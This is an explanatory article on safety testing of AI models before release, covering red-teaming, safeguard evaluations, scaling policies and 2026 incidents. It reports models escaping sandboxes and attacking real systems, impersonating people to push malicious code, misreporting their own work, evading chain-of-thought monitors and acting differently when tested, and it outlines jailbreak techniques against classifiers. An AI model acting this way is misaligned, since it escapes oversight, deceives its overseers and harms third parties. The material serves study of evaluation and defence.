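# AI safety evaluations before deployment: why they are valued, and what failures after release show about them

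## What a safety evaluation before release is

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a test, done before an AI model is released, of the harm the model could do or of how well its safeguards hold. The models are general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training can give such a model abilities that its developer never aimed for, such as skill at breaking into computers. A developer therefore has to examine a model to learn what it can do, which is the starting point of *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023).

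A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the model through extra training that teaches it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model. Most of these are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Testers can switch a classifier off, but they can't do the same with trained refusals. To test the model without those refusals, the developer may have to train a separate "helpful-only" version that complies with every request.

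Shevlane and colleagues define deployment as making a model available for use, whether in a product or through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model). Deployment can also be internal, with only the developer's own staff using the model, so a test "before release" may still come after the model has started doing real work. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that internal use might need its own tests, especially if the model helps write code for further AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), OpenAI assessed how GPT-6.2 Astra behaved before widening its use inside the company, and built a central system that monitors the models'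 tasks and can stop them.

A developer can give the same model both a general release, open to anyone, and a restricted release, open only to approved customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use it. When Fable blocks a request in those fields, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Whether a model is safe to release therefore depends on who can use it and which safeguards it has.

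### The kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, sorts the tests by aim in its *Issue Brief*, a preliminary taxonomy. It lists capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies. It does not list tests of how a model tends to behave, which Shevlane and colleagues weight equally with tests of capability.

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in a dangerous field. The Forum places it after the model has been trained to follow instructions but before safeguards are added, when the model is usually at its strongest. Testers may use any method they have, including careful prompts, further training, or extra software that lets the model work in steps. The Forum thinks they should also have a particular attacker in mind, such as a thief who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it. In one recent test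 of this kind, OpenAI had its models try to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

A success of that sort shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better prompts or tools might have succeeded. The Forum describes these tests as finding a model's "upper bound". Testers aim for that, but their results establish only a lower bound on what the model can do. Even a high score can mislead. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that a model may recite dangerous facts that are just as easy to find online, and that a model will score too well if its training data included the test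 questions.

Safeguard evaluations come later, once the protections are in place, and measure how well those protections prevent harmful use. The Forum wants testers to repeat them whenever the developer retrains the model, changes the safeguards, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. Testers mainly send harmful requests, plainly worded or disguised, and count how many get through. Even if every attack they try fails, others may still work.

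An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. In the Forum's example, one group gets the model, another gets only web search, and both attempt specific steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results is the risk that the model adds. The Forum doesn't tie these studies to a particular stage, but the version tested affects what they measure. A trial without safeguards measures what the model could contribute, while a trial with them measures what an ordinary customer would gain.

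Studies with human participants give noisy results. In a 2024 RAND study on planning biological attacks, cited by CSET, differences in the participants' expertise mattered more than access to a language model. The results can also be hard to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a recent exercise in which participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time saved looks large, but the 15 days were not measured with a control group, and it is unclear whether producing an unworkable plan faster counts as uplift. Researchers cannot carry out biological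 attacks to test the plans, so these studies rely on proxies.

Tests of behaviour, which Shevlane and colleagues call alignment evaluations, measure what a model tends to do with its abilities, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it, resists being shut down, or colludes with other AI systems. They recommend running these tests at intervals during training as well as before release. Anthropic, for instance, ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they are weak evidence of how often Mythos 5.2 will misbehave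 for customers, because ordinary work rarely resembles these scenarios and models increasingly detect that they are being tested.

### With safeguards and without

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to test a model without its safeguards, even though no customer will get that version. Safeguards can fail: users find prompts that get past them, customers who may train the model further can remove its refusals, and thieves can take the model itself. Testing without safeguards estimates how much harm could result in those cases. Testing with them estimates what an attacker could do through ordinary access to the released model. This estimate, too, is only a minimum, because testers never find every way around the safeguards.

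Bowen and colleagues' main claim is that testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests means little without also testing whether it can answer them well, and vice versa. A model that refuses everything may still be dangerous if somebody steals it. A model that answers every dangerous question may be harmless if its answers are no good, although its developer then learns that the safeguards would not be enough for a more capable successor. Bowen and colleagues work through the four combinations of results, and their *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) applies them to four models that were already on the market.

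| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows | Model in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even for download | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| No dangerous ability | Often complies | Perhaps safe now; stronger safeguards needed before the next model | None |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Perhaps safe through the developer's own service; not for download | o1 |
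| Dangerous ability | Often complies | No release until the safeguards improve | GPT-4o |

The example is rough, and the paper calls it a proof of concept. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the same questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with about half of these requests, and the other three models complied with fewer than 15%. The paper acknowledges that its cut-offs, 60% correct answers for dangerous knowledge and 20% compliance for weak refusal, are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on the chemistry questions, so a knowledge cut-off of 50% would have moved it into the row with o1. The table's reasoning still holds, but where a model falls in it depends on the cut-offs someone chooses.

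### Red-teaming and jailbreaks

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. They play a particular attacker and change their approach when something does not work, whereas a benchmark uses the same questions for every model. The Forum values red-teaming because it finds problems that nobody had thought of, which testers can then measure more systematically. Its weakness is that the result depends on who the testers are. CSET says that their expertise, how well they work together and even their mood on the day make two exercises hard to compare.

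Red-teamers often look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single kind of forbidden behaviour. For example, a certain framing might get a model to discuss an illegal drug but not to help write malware. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviours, so an attacker can reuse it for different requests. The Forum similarly distinguishes safeguard tests that look for general weaknesses, such as a prompting technique that defeats all protections at once, from tests confined to one field, such as biology. The two kinds of jailbreak differ enormously in how dangerous they are, and knowing only that someone has jailbroken a model isn't enough to tell which kind they used.

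### Who does the testing

Developers run most of the tests themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought this was essential because a company's researchers know the model's design and have access to parts of it that outsiders don't. They also wanted outside researchers and auditors involved, and by late 2026 several outside groups were testing leading models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. So did Frontier Design and METR, an independent group that studies how well AI systems work on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of the model's alignment by AISI and by Apollo Research, a private group. The US counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

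The version of a model that third-party evaluators receive affects what they can find. Bowen and colleagues complained in 2025 that outsiders mostly got models with the safeguards already on. That has changed in at least one case. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, versions of the model with full safeguards, with the biological classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards.

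### From test to release: Claude Opus 5.5

Developers publish their results in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, is a typical recent example.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1 covers help with making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. In the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic therefore treated it as a CB-1 model and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

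The cybersecurity results make safety depend more on the safeguards. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1, which belongs to a line that Anthropic reserves for approved customers, on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. It judged the safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Even so, it temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on the classifiers' false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake.

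In tests of the model as an agent acting on a computer, without the extra safeguards of the public product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models that Anthropic evaluated. It also did worse than its predecessor in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Neither finding stopped the release, and it is fair to ask what would have. thezvi likewise asks Anthropic what higher number would have crossed the threshold in the biology tests of Mythos 5.2.

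The threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, but even a numerical threshold left room for dispute. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in September and again judged the threshold unmet when it released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. thezvi objected that the estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so a doubling could not be ruled out. By his account, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors a day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, although the measurements had barely changed.

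GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, is a clearer example of a test changing a model. SecureBio got access on October 26 and found that an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. It told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. The model had always refused with the full safeguards on, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault, which illustrates Bowen and colleagues' argument. OpenAI also adjusted what the model refuses after finding that it had become less resistant to jailbreaks, according to a passage of the card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity use as well, and it admits that the model is now less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

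### The reasons for testing

Shevlane and colleagues made an early case for these evaluations in 2023, when very few tests covered the largest-scale harms. They wanted results to inform four decisions: whether to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, what to report to outsiders, and how tightly to secure it. Defenders of testing today usually give four reasons for it, which partly overlap with that list. Testing protects the public, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard before release can still fix it or hold the model back. It guides development by showing engineers which faults to work on. It makes trade-offs visible, such as the legitimate security work lost when a developer blocks more attacks. And it supports public trust by giving outsiders some evidence to check the company's assurances against.

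## Preventing harm to the public

The argument that testing protects the public has four premises:

1. A released model can do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Tests can reveal the danger before the release.
3. Whoever decides on the release acts on what the tests find.
4. The harm begins with the release and not earlier.

If all four premises are true, a test before release comes in time to prevent harm that no later correction could repair. Each premise holds for some models and dangers but not others. Events in the summer of 2026 weakened the premise that harm starts with release more than they weakened the other three.

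### Harm that nobody can undo

Developers cannot undo every harm a model causes, so they cannot simply release it untested and fix its faults as users report them. How much harm they can undo depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control, and customers only send requests. Either company can therefore withdraw a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) noted that taking a model off a public API ends the risk from outsiders who misuse it there. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, it can no longer withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy can remove the classifiers and train the model not to refuse requests. *Why we should regulate AI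 before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the cost at as little as 200 dollars. A leak has the same effect as publication, and the essay gives the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as an example.

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't take back what users already got from it, such as the code for a cyberattack. Software makers can repair a flaw once they know of it, so a dangerous cyber ability does less harm if defenders get to use it first, but there is no comparably quick repair for a new pathogen. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to test a model before release if the developer plans to publish its weights, and a fairly strong one if the model is hosted but could help with biological weapons. It is a weaker reason to test for faults that do little damage before the developer notices them.

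### Three releases that tests changed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a small group of partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as the software developer Willison noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, and announced no plans for a commercial release.

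The restriction gave the partners a few months to repair flaws. By late September, Claude Opus 5.5, whose cyber skills at least matched those of a later Mythos model, was on general release with safeguards. Whether those months were enough depends more on how many flaws the partners repaired than on how many the model found.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties the safeguards a model needs to its level of dangerous ability. It covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general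 goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the results of further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on known flaws. On OpenAI's newer set of V8 flaws, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways through the defences of both. On September 1, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level.

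OpenAI released Astra anyway, with limits. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions, and more defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring were left to deal with the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

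OpenAI has since followed this pattern. On November 5 it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers, and planned to widen access over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as serious. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. A restricted release is supposed to bring this benefit, though the figures come from the company selling the model.

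On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October as planned. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the safety team found the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users a false account of what it had done. The model had also become better at persisting when a task became hard. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off. A more persistent model is more useful, but it is also more likely to go beyond the limits of its task.

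Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents the gap as time the company took to build stronger safeguards. But according to passages thezvi quotes from the new model's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it reported poorly to users. The company evidently judged the new model safe enough to release, but an outsider can't tell from these statements how much the two models differed.

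### Where tests disagree or do not settle the matter

In all three cases, the tests revealed a danger before the model's public release. But tests sometimes give conflicting results. For example, two sets of tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders.

OpenAI's test used the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and recorded whether a model tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. AISI also tested Astra before its release, in simulated scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. In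 some runs, Astra continued after AISI had explicitly told it the targets were out of bounds.

Part of the difference may come from OpenAI counting attempts and AISI counting completed attacks, since a more capable model completes more of what it attempts. OpenAI had also based its test on a recent incident and had been training Astra to respect restrictions, so Astra may have learned to behave well specifically in situations like that one. AISI cautioned that it ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that Astra may have acted differently because it recognised a simulation. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of what customers would see. But it is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's zero, because a model that never misbehaves in one scenario can misbehave often in another.

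The other difficulty is that a test can give a clear score and still leave the decision open. Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining changes to its safety policy, calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the passes don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

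Anthropic has responded to such doubt by adding the safeguards anyway. This is sensible when the safeguard is a classifier the company already has. Acting on doubt is much harder when the only adequate precaution is to stop, because the company must then give up a product on evidence it considers inconclusive.

### What obliges a developer to act

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic forced the three decisions described above. For some years Anthropic had tried to bind itself in advance through its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which set levels of ability and the protections each one required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

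Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a dangerous model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one like it. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can show it has the risk contained, Anthropic will also delay until it matches them.

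The common case lies between those two. Suppose tests show that a new Claude model could help cause a catastrophe, and a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. The old policy required Anthropic to stop until it had adequate protections. The new one doesn't commit Anthropic to delay in that situation, but Anthropic does promise to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons and to publish regular reports on the risks.

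Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together, so if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on leading models. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told the press that competition had grown and effective regulation was missing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitment is worth much.

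The collective action argument is serious, and a pause by one company could well leave total risk unchanged or higher. But accepting it means that a test result alone no longer triggers a pause, because the decision now depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals. Anthropic can also change the policy again with its board's approval, and the changelog in a later version lists four more revisions by July 8.

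Developers have since behaved better than the weaker promise might suggest. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome. Still, neither company gave up much. Anthropic kept developing the Mythos line and later sold it to approved customers, and OpenAI released a replacement within two months. There is no known case yet of a developer permanently abandoning a model while a competitor sold an equivalent. One remedy, suggested by the policy itself, is for third parties to decide whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough.

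### Harm before release

METR's 2025 essay argues that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company that developed it. Assuming that a product is safe until its release makes sense for cars or toys, which mainly endanger the customer and which makers can test before anyone buys them. METR describes three ways an AI model could cause harm before release.

A test before release does little to stop somebody from stealing a model's weights. METR adds that a company can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping that use, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if the company never runs the model again. Employees could also misuse the model in secret, and a test done after internal use has begun cannot prevent that. AI agents could pursue goals that nobody gave them, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside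 computers, and they could start during training.

A company's staff can use a model long before it is announced. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use from February 24, six weeks before the announcement, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, hugobowne's summary of the model's card. Staff therefore had access well before the partners, whose access was restricted.

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped a test environment that should have been closed and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to share models and data. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that they had built their own message board. GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model, which OpenAI had never released and has since deactivated,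 both took part, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If so, the models were more dangerous during the test than they would have been with customers using them. It is good practice to run capability evaluations without safeguards and against hard targets, but an escape does the most damage under those conditions.

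AISI had a similar experience in the same month. On July 28 it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge (about 8%), an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case an agent used fake identities to try to get a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI believes no real harm resulted. It had deliberately allowed internet access, had switched off the classifiers that block malicious activity, and had not told the agents to stay off the open internet. It also had no real-time monitoring of the runs. The set-up was therefore partly to blame, and the 8% should not be read as a rate for other tests.

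Anthropic and Meta have also reported escapes from their own test environments. These incidents support METR's warning about agents but are not evidence for or against theft or misuse by staff. They still refute the premise that harm begins with release, though much of the possible harm does begin then, especially harm by malicious customers. METR accepts this narrower claim. It grants that testing before release can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or from spreading knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, and it calls such testing likely necessary.

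### Testing earlier and containing the tests

Running fewer dangerous tests would prevent some accidents. Without the cyber evaluation, those agents would not have broken into Hugging Face that week. But OpenAI would have gone on training and using the same models without knowing what they would do. Accidents can also happen during training, as on September 20, when an OpenAI research model got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot with no safety test under way.

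METR therefore asks for testing to begin, at the latest, before a company's staff start to use a model widely, and for forecasts of the model's abilities before training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, made the same case after the July breach, saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm" (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). In November OpenAI took a step in this direction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside groups to work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

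Testing models earlier helps only if they stay contained during the tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed after July. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for getting results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run longer, until August 28. It separated risky work from the internet more strictly, so that a single breach should not be enough for a model to get out. It also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

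The escape of September 20 came after those changes. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. Under its own rule for the most serious alerts, staff were to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 18. OpenAI now keeps the live internet out of its training environments for frontier models, and it has built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would shorten the delay between the decision to stop and the stop itself, but not the time people take to decide.

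Testing an agent without internet access is safer, but it shows less about what the agent would do with access, which many customers will give it. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and after the incident it concluded that testers should have to justify such access each time and should watch the runs live.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. If he is right, there will be models that nobody can test safely, and developers will have to decide whether to build them before training starts. METR wants developers to avoid building models that their protections cannot handle. CFG goes further and wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development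 starts. Evidence about such systems would have to come from forecasts and tests of weaker models.

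## Guiding development and revealing trade-offs

Only a small part of what testers learn affects the decision whether to release a model. Most of their findings go to engineers, who change the model or its safeguards and test again. A developer who uses tests as feedback in this way may improve the score without removing the fault. Tests can also measure how much work a safeguard blocks, how much computing it uses and how much delay it adds. People can agree on these measurements and still disagree about how much to give up for safety.

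### Finding a fault and fixing it

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user, and found two flaws. In some circumstances, they would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but it does not report that anyone tried the attack again. CAISI had early access to the product but did this red-teaming on the released version, so the case shows a fast repair rather than a fault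 caught before release.

From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, then retested them after OpenAI strengthened them. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product and others to retrain its classifiers. One set of faults let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks still existed, but developing one triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished. OpenAI does not report success rates before and after the changes, or how long the repairs took. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had deep access to the systems but adds no figures.

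Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains from a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists faults the institutes found before and after release. For example, early classifiers let harmful content through if a note falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it, which Anthropic patched. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that encoded the conversation, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards against that whole class of attack. They had also built a system that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still working on its response when it published the list. The list gives no repair times either.

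*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for before-and-after figures. It describes attacks much like the ones the institutes reported. Anthropic's older system checked the request and the answer separately. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked innocent. The researchers replaced the older system with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

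They then paid red-teamers to attack both systems with eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older system had 13 in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. A count of two is too small for a precise ratio, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

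Retesting does not always show that a fix has worked. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. AISI tested the next model in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every one, often within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company worked to reproduce and counter each jailbreak before launch, and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

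There is evidence that the feedback makes some systems harder to break. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which looks like the same comparison. AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Davies also found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. If so, developers can't expect safeguards to improve as a side effect of making models smarter. They have to work on safeguards deliberately, which requires knowing where the faults are.

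Testers can only help before launch if they get the model in time. Anthropic did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before releasing it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

### Training towards the test

Suppose testers report 50 successful attacks and the developer adds them to a classifier's training data. The classifier learns to recognise those 50 and gets a perfect score when the developer repeats the test. An attacker who changes the wording may still get through. The score therefore overstates how much the system's behaviour has improved, and the developer may not know it.

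One of OpenAI's own repairs shows that a perfect score can cover as little as a single attack. Its automated search for jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. With the best universal jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking problems, while the safeguards were on. After OpenAI added countermeasures, the model solved none with the same jailbreak. The repair was worth making because the jailbreak barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. But OpenAI's tests after the repair covered only that jailbreak, and AISI was finding others in the same system.

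A score can also become a worse measure of what it is supposed to track, even if nobody trains on the test questions. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well and how safely a model answers health questions. It awards points for each useful thing an answer contains, so longer answers tend to score higher. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the raw score rose from 63.1 to 64.2, while the average answer grew from 2,904 characters to 4,222. The score corrected for length fell from 57.7 to 50.9, a decline that the raw score did not show. OpenAI does not say that it trained GPT-5.1 towards the test, and some of the extra text may have helped patients. The size of the correction is also a choice.

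The usual response is to keep some tests hidden from the people who build the model. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* separates development evaluations, which engineers use throughout training, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the development team runs at major milestones. Google strictly controls the assurance questions and passes only high-level findings back to the engineers. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar precaution by comparing classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used in training. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that worked best on those same exchanges. This probably did little harm, since equal weights did almost as well for their best combination, but it is an example of how easily developers can end up tuning a system on the data they set aside to test it.

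Hiding a test also makes it less useful as feedback. An engineer who hears only that the model is "weak on disguised chemistry requests" learns much less about what to fix than one who sees the request that succeeded. But once the engineer has used that request for a repair, it can no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar requests. It can still show whether an old fault has come back, and OpenAI runs such regression tests on GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the tester's version of this difficulty, which is telling companies enough to fix their safeguards without revealing AISI's full methods.

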